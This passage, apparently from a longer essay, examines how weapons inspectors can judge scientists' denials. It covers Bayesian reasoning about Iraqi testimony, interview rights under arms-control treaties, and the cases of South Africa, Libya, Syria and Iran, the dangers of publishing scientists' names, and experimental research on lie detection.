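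To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose an inspector is 70% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and a scientist denies it. The scientist is certain to deny it if there are no weapons, and 95% likely to deny it if there are. Of every 1,000 such cases, 700 involve hidden weapons, and the scientist denies them in 665. He also denies them in all 300 cases without weapons. After a denial, the chance that there are weapons is therefore 665 out of 965, or about 69%, which is only one percentage point lower than before the interview.

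Fourteen denials would lower the inspector's belief to about 53% if the scientists' answers were independent. But the answers are not independent if the scientists all fear the same government or if none of them knows about the weapons, and in the extreme case fourteen denials provide no more evidence than one.

Suppose the scientist also says where Iraq buried the bombs it destroyed, and inspectors dig there. If Iraq did destroy its weapons, the probability that the digging confirms his story is 0.8 rather than 1, because metal may have scattered or he may misremember the place. If Iraq kept its weapons, the probability is 0.2, since it could still have buried some bombs as a deception. When the digging confirms the story, the inspector's belief that Iraq kept its weapons falls from 69% to about 36%. The confirmation changes this belief more than the denial did because it is only a quarter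 as likely if Iraq kept its weapons as if it destroyed them, while the denial was 0.95 times as likely.

The test can also hurt an honest witness. If the inspectors dig and find nothing to support his account, their belief in hidden weapons rises to about 90% under the same numbers. An honest scientist who misremembers the place would have done better to say nothing specific. This gives honest people a reason to be vague, especially about events twelve years earlier.

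The nearest real case was the excavation of R-400 bombs at the Al-Aziziyah firing range. By March 2003 the digging there had accounted for all but 29 of the 157 bombs Iraq said it had destroyed, and two of the recovered bombs still held liquid containing traces of anthrax. Laboratory tests for UNMOVIC later showed that the anthrax was identical to the strain Iraq said it had chosen for its weapons. The same strain was found in samples UNSCOM had taken in 1996 from the place at Al Hakam where Iraq said it had dumped agent. Iraq had made specific claims that turned out to be correct.

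But these results confirmed only part of what Iraq needed to prove. They showed that Iraq had destroyed many of the bombs where it said it had. The laboratory could identify the anthrax but couldn't measure how many litres had soaked into the ground. A government that wanted to keep a secret stockpile might well have destroyed some of its bombs and told the truth about those. If the probability of a successful dig when Iraq still has other weapons is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the inspector's belief in hidden weapons falls only to about 62%. The 36% figure is reasonable for the fate of the R-400 bombs but too low for Iraq's weapons as a whole.

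The evidence also came late. The digging took place in the last weeks before the invasion, and UNMOVIC reported the match between the anthrax strains in November 2003. Iraq had first provided remains of its biological bombs in the 1990s, so an earlier and more complete excavation was possible.

Even a complete excavation could not have shown that no other weapons existed anywhere in Iraq. UNMOVIC concluded that proving a negative is very difficult for any inspected country and in many cases "a mission impossible". The survey group had the same problem even though the whole country was open to it. It could not entirely rule out that someone had moved material to Syria before the war. Duelfer thought that if a surprise emerged, it would most likely involve biological weapons, which need only small facilities.

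Duelfer nevertheless had better reason than the inspectors to believe the denials. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he argued that so many of the people involved could now be questioned that someone would probably have given a concrete sign of any surviving weapons. Denials are informative when people who know the truth are reasonably likely to reveal it. Suppose hidden weapons had only a one-in-five chance of staying secret. Unanimous denials would then lower a belief in hidden weapons from 70% to about 32%, a larger drop than a successful dig would produce.

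### Whether Iraq's lies justified the disbelief

People who distrusted the scientists had good reasons. Iraq had denied its biological weapons programme for four years, and the scientists had helped with cover stories convincing enough to fool experts. Every "full, final and complete" declaration had turned out to be incomplete. Tamimi's hidden designs show that Iraqis were still deceiving inspectors in 2003. UNMOVIC found that the early lies had made it almost impossible for Iraq to remove the suspicion that it was hiding more.

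In the calculation, the lies justified both starting with a high belief in hidden weapons and giving denials little weight. An inspector who started at 95% instead of 70% would still be about 82% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons after the denial and a successful dig. Two reasonable people could therefore have watched the same excavation and formed very different views on whether Iraq was armed.

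The lies did not justify treating denials as evidence that weapons existed. If scientists would say the same thing whether or not there were weapons, their answers should not change an inspector's belief. In June 2003, Blix similarly warned the Security Council against concluding that Iraq had banned items merely because it had not accounted for them. He also observed that for many years neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had made any significant find of weapons, which could mean that Iraq had either destroyed them or hidden them well.

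The lies also did not justify ignoring details that inspectors could check. Inspectors could test directions to a firing range just as easily when they came from a liar. The distrust should have led inspectors and governments to give less weight to general assurances and more to statements that could be proved false, such as those about the location of a bomb or the strain of a bacterium.

Iraq's continuing evasiveness was a harder problem. Inspectors and governments could reasonably ask why a country with no weapons would keep obstructing them when this led to sanctions and eventually war. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, argues that Iraq's leaders had no good option, because further admissions made an end to the sanctions unlikely and continued denial also kept them in place. She adds that the leaders had trouble controlling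 the people who were supposed to carry out their decisions. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, but officials kept behaving as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar she gave, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

The survey group's evidence fits her argument. The military industries hid some of their purchases from Iraq's own monitoring directorate, which was responsible for answering the inspectors. Huwaysh claimed that some scientists had done forbidden research without telling him. Before inspectors visited the security services, officers hid papers about prisoners, human rights abuses and Saddam Hussein's family. In 1998 Saddam refused to let inspectors into a Baath Party headquarters because he thought they could reveal his location to American bombers.

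These habits made Iraq look guilty, and Western intelligence services found it hard to tell ordinary secrecy from the concealment of banned weapons. But a dictatorship without them would have behaved in much the same way, so the evasiveness was weaker evidence than it appeared.

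## Interviews under other weapons agreements and the risks to named scientists

Iraq accepted its interview rules because it had lost a war. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that inspectors in Iraq had far more rights than in any nuclear disarmament effort since the defeat of Germany in 1945. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who inspected for the IAEA in Iraq, South Africa and Libya. States that join agreements voluntarily have conceded much less, and most states would have to join an AI agreement voluntarily.

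### What states accept voluntarily

The main interview clause for chemical weapons is paragraph 46 in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. It lets inspectors question anyone who works at a facility, but only "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party". The treaty therefore gives government officials a right to attend, whereas UNMOVIC tried to interview Iraqi scientists without an official in the room.

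The official can also block a question. Suppose an inspector asks a plant chemist why a production line stood idle in May, and the official objects that this is irrelevant to the inspection. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the question goes to the government in writing, and the government answers in place of the chemist, who may know the reason. The inspectors can note in their report that the state refused an interview or blocked an answer, along with any reason it gave. These notes might reveal a pattern if officials keep objecting to the same subject. But a single objection is weak evidence of a violation, because chemical companies have trade secrets.

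The clause covers a facility's personnel but does not mention former staff. The state also influences interviews in other ways. It provides interpreters where the inspectors need them, and it can reject an individual inspector in advance without giving a reason. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says that government escort officers accompany the inspectors and guide the plant's staff during the inspection.

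These rules have one advantage over those in Iraq, where a scientist had to decide whether to meet the inspectors alone and the authorities could draw conclusions from his choice. A chemist interviewed under the convention does not face that choice, so nobody can suspect him because of it. He will not reveal a secret in front of an official, but he can safely explain things that the inspectors can check on site.

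The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a separate right to interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff after a suspected chemical attack. These people can describe the attack, but few will know who made the weapon.

The IAEA's rules on interviews are vaguer. Its Statute gives inspectors access to "any person who by reason of his occupation deals with" nuclear materials, equipment or facilities under safeguards, the checks meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The state may have its officials accompany the inspectors. In practice, the inspectors' rights depend on which agreements each country has signed. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, IAEA members adopted a Model Additional Protocol in 1997 to give inspectors more information and access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols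 to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, pointed out in 2015 that the protocol does not specifically provide for interviews. He thought the IAEA could still request them to gather information, but only about uranium, plutonium and research on the nuclear fuel cycle. On his reading, inspectors had no right to ask about tests of a bomb's explosives if the tests used no nuclear material. An AI agreement that covered only chips would similarly give inspectors no right to ask about algorithms.

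In theory the IAEA can also demand a special inspection, but Kelley argues that it has lost this right by hardly ever using it. He counts two uses, one in Romania in 1992, which had invited the inspectors, and one in North Korea in 1993, which refused. The IAEA prefers what it calls transparency visits, which are informal and which both sides can describe as voluntary.

### South Africa and Libya

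South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and destroyed most of the records. In 1993 it announced what it had done and invited the IAEA to check. The inspectors faced much the same problem as they had with Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons, but they understood the scope of South Africa's programme within six months. Kelley was the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, and investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field.

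The South African government gave inspectors access to its people, sites and surviving records, and granted every request to visit other industrial and scientific organisations. It decided in advance that inspectors could not ask about foreign suppliers, because the answers could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the military systems that might have carried the weapons. Kelley thought these limits reasonable, but the first one withheld a kind of information that had proved very useful in Iraq, where evidence from foreign suppliers exposed the biological programme.

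The inspectors could manage without it partly because they could measure the nuclear material. South Africa had declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium in 1991, and the IAEA spent hundreds of person-days reconciling the figures for how much uranium the country had enriched and where that uranium had gone. If the government had kept a bomb, some uranium should have been missing. UNMOVIC had no comparable way to check how much anthrax Iraq had poured into the ground.

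Kelley, who is judging his own work, writes that as far as the inspectors could tell, everything South Africa had declared about its weapons was true. It is hard for others to check this or to establish how much the inspectors learned from interviews. In the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day inspections, and when some of them turned up in 2008, it shredded them.

Libya was under more pressure when it decided to disclose its programme. In October 2003 Britain and other countries intercepted a shipment of parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges bound for Libya. The United States had also recently invaded Iraq. In December Libya revealed that it had a set of drawings for a nuclear weapon, supplied from Pakistan, which Western intelligence had not known about. The Libyans said they had never looked at the drawings.

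Kelley and a French colleague had one day to study them. They worked out which machine tools, explosives and other equipment Libya would have needed to build the device, then asked the organisation that had run the programme to show them where Libya had these. They visited about 20 facilities. This is a good way to prepare for interviews, because the inspectors knew what a weapons programme would require before they asked anyone what Libya had.

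When the inspectors met the managers of Libya's missile programme, some of their hosts from the nuclear programme left the room. The two groups had been competing for money, and the missile staff thought the nuclear programme unnecessary. Their rivalry helped the inspectors see that the programmes were largely separate.

Even so, Libya refused to hand over government orders and financial records. Kelley thought officials were mainly protecting themselves from evidence of corruption, which would be another secret that had little to do with weapons. The inspectors noticed that every site Libya had declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli, but no government had briefed them on the programme and they had no independent information to follow up. They found no sign that their hosts were hiding anything, but they had little means of detecting it if they were. Cooperation ended quickly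 once the United States and Britain had agreed that Libya had made great progress, and the sanctions had been lifted.

### Syria before and after December 2024

Syria is a second case in which inspectors could compare a government's claims with what emerged after it fell. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people, and gave up around 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and precursors. It always denied using such weapons in the civil war, but three international inquiries concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine, according to The Star's *Chemical weapons inspectors granted access to Assad-era sites in Syria, say sources* (2025).

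After Assad fell in December 2024, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, called this an opportunity to clarify the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme (OPCW, 2025). The old government had declared 26 sites. According to Noon Post's *Damascus Reopens the Chemical File… What Did the Assad Regime Conceal?* (2026), the OPCW came to suspect more than 100 others, based on data from the new authorities, documents and interviews with experts from the former programme. Some of these sites may turn out to have had civilian uses.

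Former scientists also talked to people outside the OPCW, including a Syrian group that documents chemical attacks. The group's head, Nidal Shikhani, said that interviews with the scientists had helped it identify dozens of possible sites, The Media Line's *Inspectors Warn* reported.

Inspectors then found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, Newsday reported in May 2026. By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs in its first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Jeles (2026) reported for the state news agency, in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, that the new government had also given the OPCW around 100,000 documents.

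The interviews may have led inspectors to some of these weapons, but the inspectors gained access to sites and documents at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the interviews added. The case is also more a test of the Syrian government's declaration than of individual scientists, whose earlier answers would make a better comparison with Iraq. Still, both governments said they had given up their chemical weapons, which was essentially true in Iraq but false in Syria. An inspector who had learned from Iraq to believe such denials would have been wrong in Syria.

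A state's decision to disclose appears to matter much more than the rules under which inspectors question its staff. Syria's government changed in December 2024 while the convention's interview clause stayed the same, and the new government had good reason to expose Assad's secrets and none to protect them. In South Africa, limited and voluntary terms were enough because the government wanted inspectors to confirm its account. In Iraq, inspectors had much stronger rights but obtained few admissions while the government was still resisting.

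This conclusion rests on a few countries, and outside pressure influenced what several of them decided. Good rules may also matter more when a government is divided or undecided, because a clear right to interview people gives officials who want to cooperate an argument against colleagues who don't. But Assad's fall made his staff more forthcoming than any interview clause could have.

### Iran's refusals

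Iran has long resisted letting inspectors question its nuclear scientists. The Independent reported that an IAEA team arrived in Tehran in January 2012 to ask about suspected weapons research and hoped to get permission to talk to key scientists. The issue was still unresolved in 2015, when Iran was negotiating a nuclear agreement with six powers. Nicoullaud wrote that the Supreme Leader had vehemently forbidden his negotiators to let inspectors see the scientists.

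Hibbs and Persbo (2015) recount in *Verification in Iran* that Iran had also refused to answer the IAEA's questions in December 2014 and then suspended its cooperation for a time. They observed that if the IAEA wanted access to individuals to settle its questions about past weapons work, it would have to rely on Iran's basic safeguards agreement and whatever else Iran chose to permit.

The scientists might not have revealed much in any case. In August and September 2003, the leaders of the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons project, met to discuss how to shrink the project and hide what remained. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, quotes minutes in which Majid Shahriari, one of the scientists, defined "overt" activities as those they could explain as part of something else, "so that we would have an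 excuse for them". Masoud Alimohammadi warned that research on neutrons had to stay secret because they had no explanation for it. These papers reached the public through Iran's main adversary, Israel, which took them from an archive in Tehran in 2018, but they describe a sensible way to prepare for inspectors.

A physicist questioned about the overt work could have described real university research without lying. Ten of the eleven scientists whom Israel later listed as killed in June 2025 had held university posts. An interviewer would have needed to know which subjects the scientists had no innocent reason to work on, and to ask about those.

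### The killings and the accusation against the IAEA

The Institute for Science and International Security reports that six Iranian nuclear scientists were killed before 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and in 2020, and attributes the attacks to Israel. For the war of June 2025, the institute identified 19 dead, including the eleven on Israel's list. Other counts are lower, partly because the 19 include one scientist's wife and an AI expert who may have died only because he was near an explosion in the next building. Many of the scientists' relatives were also killed.

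Iran had for years accused the IAEA of endangering its scientists. In November 2011 its envoy complained that the agency had made them targets by publishing their names in a report. According to *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011), the report named one scientist and alluded to researchers at three universities without naming them. The IAEA declined to comment. Several attacks took place before the report came out, so it could not have caused those.

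The accusation became more specific two months later. On 11 January 2012 a man on a motorbike killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, a 32-year-old scientist, by attaching a magnetic bomb to his car. Iran's deputy ambassador told the UN Security Council that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, and said this suggested that UN agencies might have leaked information. *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that an IAEA spokeswoman replied that the agency had not released his name and added, "We do not know him." Even if he had met inspectors, that would not show that anyone at the IAEA had passed on his name.

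Iran repeated the charge in 2025. On 10 June, three days before the war began, an Iranian intelligence source claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed (TASS, *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran — intelligence source*). In July an Iranian consul general blamed IAEA staff for the deaths of 16 scientists, alleging that they had leaked information and provided addresses (Singh, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*, 2025). In 2026 Iranian officials were still accusing the agency's head of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

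These claims come from a government with an interest in discrediting the inspectors, and Israel had other ways to learn the names. The archive it took in 2018 recorded who had attended the Amad meetings. Three of the earlier victims had taken part in Sesame, a scientific project in Jordan whose members included Iran and Israel. Nicoullaud saw no link between the killings and the IAEA's inspections, but thought the scientists' trips to Amman had made it easy for an intelligence service to collect information about them.

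Governments had published some names themselves. In 2007 the Security Council put Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a physicist who had helped lead the Amad Plan, on its sanctions list. A car bomb wounded him in November 2010, and Israel killed him in June 2025. The sanctions list may not have led the attackers to him, since he was already prominent. But it publicly identified him as important to the nuclear or missile programme, as an inspectorate's list of key scientists would.

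### What a list of names can cost

The IAEA is supposed to keep such information confidential. Iran's safeguards agreement bars the agency from giving any state or person what it learns through inspections, but lets it share specific information with its Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. The results of interviews under resolution 1441 were likewise meant for the whole Security Council. Any government that receives a scientist's name could pass it to its own intelligence services.

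Inspectorates have also had trouble keeping secrets. Kelley writes that insiders more than once gave away sensitive information from the inspections in Iraq, and that some inspectors showed the Iraqis classified documents, hoping to speed things up. UNSCOM brought a contract interpreter to its meeting with Hussein Kamel in Amman. Kamel wanted him out of the room at once and said, "He works for me!" That would explain why the official record lists an interpreter from the Jordanian court instead. If the first interpreter had stayed, Baghdad might have heard everything Kamel said.

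The IAEA acknowledged that it had no security procedures that could protect Libya's weapon drawings, so it refused to take physical possession of them and had them stored in the United States and Britain. That solution would not work for a list of scientists who feared those two governments or their allies.

A false accusation that inspectors leaked information can do much of the same damage as a true one, because a scientist who has seen colleagues killed may avoid inspectors without proof that they betrayed anyone. He also has to fear his own government. In 2025 Iran executed Roozbeh Vadi, a former nuclear scientist it accused of giving Israel information that helped it target his colleagues, according to The Annapurna Express' *Iran sends its top nuclear scientists into hiding*. An inspector's most useful question is often who else worked on a project, and an Iranian scientist who answered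 it could now face the same charge as Vadi.

The killings have also made interviews harder to arrange. Iran International, citing *The Telegraph*, reported in August 2025 that Iran had moved most of its surviving nuclear scientists to safe houses and given their university teaching to people with no connection to the programme. Israel reportedly had a list of around 100 people. A scientist in hiding would have to meet an inspector at an agreed place and time, and an assassin who learned those details could use them. Those killed included two of the men who had planned in 2003 how to conceal the weapons work, so inspectors can no longer interview them.

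Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA the day after the June ceasefire. Further American and Israeli strikes followed between February and April 2026. In *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed — Urgently* (2026), FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, urged the United States to support new inspections and interviews. But in August Iran's atomic chief said inspectors could not even visit the bombed sites until the two sides had agreed on a procedure for wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

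Inspectors still need names, as they did in Iraq, and in Syria they have a further reason to know who worked on the programme. Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, worries that former officials may still have access to chemical weapons materials or information.

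Inspectors could reduce the danger by asking for a person's role before their name, by keeping names out of reports to governments, and by letting only a few vetted staff see the full list. These precautions would make leaks less likely but also make it harder for outsiders to check the inspectors' conclusions. They would not protect people whose names a spy had stolen or a government had already published.

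## Experiments on detecting lies and drawing out information

UNMOVIC took ten weeks to get its first private interview with an Iraqi scientist. Its inspectors then had to decide whether to believe him, with little evidence beyond his answers. Psychologists have studied this problem in several hundred experiments in which some volunteers lie and others tell the truth. Unlike the inspectors, the experimenters know who is lying.

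### Judging people by how they look and sound

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who judged whether someone was lying without special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, because most people tend to believe what they hear.

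On these figures, an impression of dishonesty is almost useless as evidence. The judges thought 47% of liars were lying, but they thought the same of 39% of honest people, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. An inspector who was 70% sure that a scientist was lying, and then thought he seemed dishonest, should have become only about 74% sure.

Professional experience does not help much in detecting lies. Police officers, judges and others with relevant experience were right 54.5% of the time on average, against 53.3% for novices, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*. When Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, let 30 experienced police officers question mock suspects however they liked, the officers were right 56.7% of the time, which is still close to chance. Professionals are also more inclined than other people to disbelieve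 what they are told, according to Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*. In Iraq, where the most important denials were true, that tendency would have made an inspector's judgement worse.

Lies are hard to detect mainly because liars give little away. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, but that the signs are weak. In a survey described in Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, deception researchers disagreed about whether liars fidget more or less than honest people.

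Recent findings are no more encouraging. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) tested 330 adults, who distinguished lies from truths at around chance level and overestimated their ability. Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, studied 246 people. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated true statements as slightly more credible, but they were no better at judging false ones.

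*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data and examined the fact that these experiments nearly always contain equal numbers of lies and truths. Inspectors may face a very different mix. If only ten in 100 interviewees were lying, judges with the 2006 hit rates would correctly accuse about five of them and wrongly accuse 35 honest people.

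### The polygraph and the problem of rare spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. In the most common version, the examiner compares responses to the relevant questions with responses to questions that nearly everyone answers untruthfully or with some doubt. But fear of being disbelieved can produce the same responses as lying, and Iraqi scientists had many reasons to be afraid.

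The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed polygraph screening of staff at US Department of Energy laboratories. It used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the research supported.

| How examiners set the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Spies as a share of those flagged |
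|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To flag few loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the first setting, a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. With the second, a spy is about 51 times as likely to fail, which is very strong evidence for an interview. Even so, 95% of those who fail are loyal, because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy. Doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they often have a better test for the people who fail. The council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. Weapons inspectors can sometimes follow up by visiting a site, but they could not do this for 1,600 suspects.

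All 57 studies the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. The council expected the polygraph to do worse with general questions, such as whether an employee had ever revealed secrets, because people may not know what counts as a yes. It also worried that a foreign power would train its spies to beat the test, since people can deliberately alter every response the machine measures. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening. The test might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, as long as people believed it worked.

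Researchers still disagree about how well the polygraph detects lies about specific incidents. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) found that the quality of the research had hardly changed and that the council's conclusions still stood. Honts and colleagues, one of whom worked for a company that sells lie-detection tests, pooled 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between the test's results and the truth. They also found that accuracy rose with the examinee's motivation, which would be encouraging for serious cases. But even if they are right, a test that accurate would still flag far more loyal employees than spies in a population like the one the council considered.

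A different test measures recognition. The examiner shows a series of words or pictures, one of which means something only to a person with inside knowledge, and looks for a reaction to it. Japanese police use the test about 5,000 times a year, but Honts and colleagues point out that nobody has established its accuracy outside the laboratory. To use it, an inspector would already have to know a secret detail that the interviewee's innocent colleagues had never heard.

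### Withholding evidence until the interviewee has committed to an account

Interviewers do better when they compare what someone says with what they already know, but a person who learns the evidence first can change their account to fit it. Iraq did this in 1998, when it changed its figures after learning what UNSCOM's laboratories had found on its missile warheads. A method called strategic use of evidence is meant to prevent this by having the interviewer ask for a full account first and reveal the evidence late and in stages.

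In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, the interviewer first mentions information that the suspect recently visited the central station. He reveals only later that a camera filmed the suspect there, collecting a package from a deposit box at a particular time. An innocent traveller would probably have mentioned the station without prompting, but a guilty one may have avoided the subject or denied being there, and now has to change his story.

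Hartwig taught this method to some of 82 police trainees. The trainees then questioned 82 mock suspects, some lying and some truthful. Trained interviewers judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers. Liars also contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them. If the trainees were equally good at recognising liars and honest people, training raised the likelihood ratio of an accusation from about 1.3 to about 6.

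In another of Hartwig's experiments, 116 people watched interviews with 58 mock suspects. Those who saw the interviewer disclose the evidence late correctly judged whether the suspect was lying 61.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw early disclosure. Late disclosure therefore helped even people who only watched, though they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) considers this the most promising method for human interviewers. It cites two pooled estimates of the effect, 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. But interviewers need reliable evidence from another source before they begin. UNSCOM had such evidence in its import records, while UNMOVIC had very little about the anthrax that Iraq said it had poured away.

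The method also works better on a lone suspect than on a government programme. Officials who debrief the first scientist after his interview can learn the evidence the inspectors used and prepare the others. Inspectors could delay this by questioning several people at the same time or using a different piece of evidence with each.

Honest people sometimes contradict the evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further. The evidence may also be wrong. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* reports that false evidence makes guilty suspects less likely to confess and is linked to false confessions by innocent ones. The Niger papers, which described an Iraqi uranium purchase, were forged, so an Iraqi official who denied the purchase would have contradicted the evidence while telling the truth.

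### Unexpected questions and separate witnesses

An interviewer who lacks independent evidence can try to check one witness's account against another's. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes an experiment by Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, and his colleagues. They told pairs of people to lie or tell the truth about having had lunch together, and gave every pair time to prepare. Interviewers then asked some predictable questions and some surprising ones, such as who had sat closest to the door, and had each person draw the restaurant. Honest partners could rely on memory, but each liar had to guess what the other would invent.

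The lying pairs agreed with each other less than the honest pairs did on the surprise questions, but just as much on the predictable ones. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reports that answers to the surprise questions could be used to correctly classify 60% to 80% of the liars and truth tellers, which implies a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 4. If two scientists had expected to be asked what a factory produced, their matching answers would therefore have been poor evidence of honesty.

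Later results are mixed. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* cites an experiment in which people lying about their travel plans gave less detail than honest travellers, again only when the question surprised them. But *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) found that interviewers who asked such questions were still no better than chance at judging honesty.

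*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) may explain the disagreement. It pooled studies of techniques that try to make lying mentally harder. Average accuracy at detecting lies was 60%, or 55% after a correction for bias. Observers scored 76% if they knew what to look for and 52% if they did not. Surprise questions may produce real differences that an interviewer misses during the conversation, so inspectors would probably do better to write down both scientists' answers and compare them afterwards.

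Liars who know about the technique can rehearse seating plans too. Memories also fade, so honest colleagues who can agree about today's lunch may disagree about a meeting twelve years ago. The engineers who disagreed about who had managed the MiG-21 project may simply have forgotten.

Interviewers can also repeat the interview. Liars usually stay consistent by memorising a story and telling it again. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) tried to prevent this by asking about central and minor details, demanding quick replies, and interviewing people again a week later without warning. Liars and truth tellers then differed in consistency and evasiveness, and statistical software could classify many of them correctly, according to *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip,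 Martínez and colleagues, 2018).

If a government insists on sending a delegation, interviewers can still watch how its members talk to one another. *Aldert Vrij*, a page on Vrij's work from the British research centre CREST, summarises an experiment in which interviewers questioned pairs together. Honest and lying pairs differed more in how much they reported and how they interacted when interviewers first played them an example of a detailed account. UNSCOM saw something similar in Vienna in 1998, when al-Saadi's experts could not support his new account of the aircraft tanks.

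### What an account contains and what it leaves out

In some methods, assessors look for signs of truth in the account itself. In the most widely used, criterion-based content analysis, they look for features that real memories tend to have, such as unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. Brennen and Magnussen report that if assessors set the standard to catch 95% of lies, they would also reject 75% of true statements. If they accepted only 1% false accusations, they would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

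Liars also give fewer checkable details. The difference is moderate, at 0.49 standard deviations across 28 comparisons, and *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021) found that it shrinks when people have an incentive to seem credible. An inspector can go and check these details, which is more useful than counting them.

These methods mostly deal with invented stories, but hiding a weapons project may not require one. A scientist can describe the rest of his work truthfully and leave the project out, as Iraq's missile engineers did. *Omission Lies* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2025) imitated this situation in an experiment funded by the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a US government body. In the experiment, 152 people followed a man who collected a package from one person and handed it to another. Some participants then told an interviewer everything, while others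 left out one or both meetings. The researchers compared only the parts that everybody could describe truthfully, and found that truth tellers mentioned more complications in those parts.

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, ran almost the same experiment with 145 people. This time complications did not reliably separate liars from truth tellers, but liars used more stock phrases, such as "eventually we got to the park". The difference was 1.12 standard deviations for people who hid one meeting and 1.30 for those who hid more. Under the usual statistical assumptions, someone who knew both groups' averages could classify about 71% of people correctly with a gap of 1.12. An inspector would not know those averages for Iraqi engineers, and the best cue changed from one year to the next.

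Computers have done somewhat better than people at analysing what someone says. Brennen and Magnussen describe two programs that classified about 70% of statements correctly, one of them using videos of real trials. When people could overrule the other program, accuracy fell to chance. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* notes that there is still little work on spontaneous, high-stakes lies.

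### Volunteers with little to lose

Participants in the 2026 experiment were 21 years old on average. The most convincing could win up to £150, and anyone the interviewer disbelieved would supposedly have to write a report. Participants could prepare for as long as they liked, but they did so alone and on the same day, whereas Iraq's scientists had a government to help them prepare their cover stories.

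Some evidence suggests that artificial conditions matter less than one might expect. Honts and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, which found that lies were about equally detectable whether or not the liars were students and whether their motivation was low or high. This is a good reason to take the experiments seriously, but even the most motivated volunteers did not have a government checking what they had said or relatives who might suffer for it.

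A more serious problem is that most content-based methods assume an honest person wants to tell the interviewer everything. In Baghdad, a scientist who knew nothing of banned weapons might still have had other secrets or been afraid to talk. He would have kept his answers short and general and avoided details that anyone could check, so he would have looked like a liar on most of these measures. Experiments whose honest participants have nothing to hide probably make the methods look more accurate than they would be with such witnesses.

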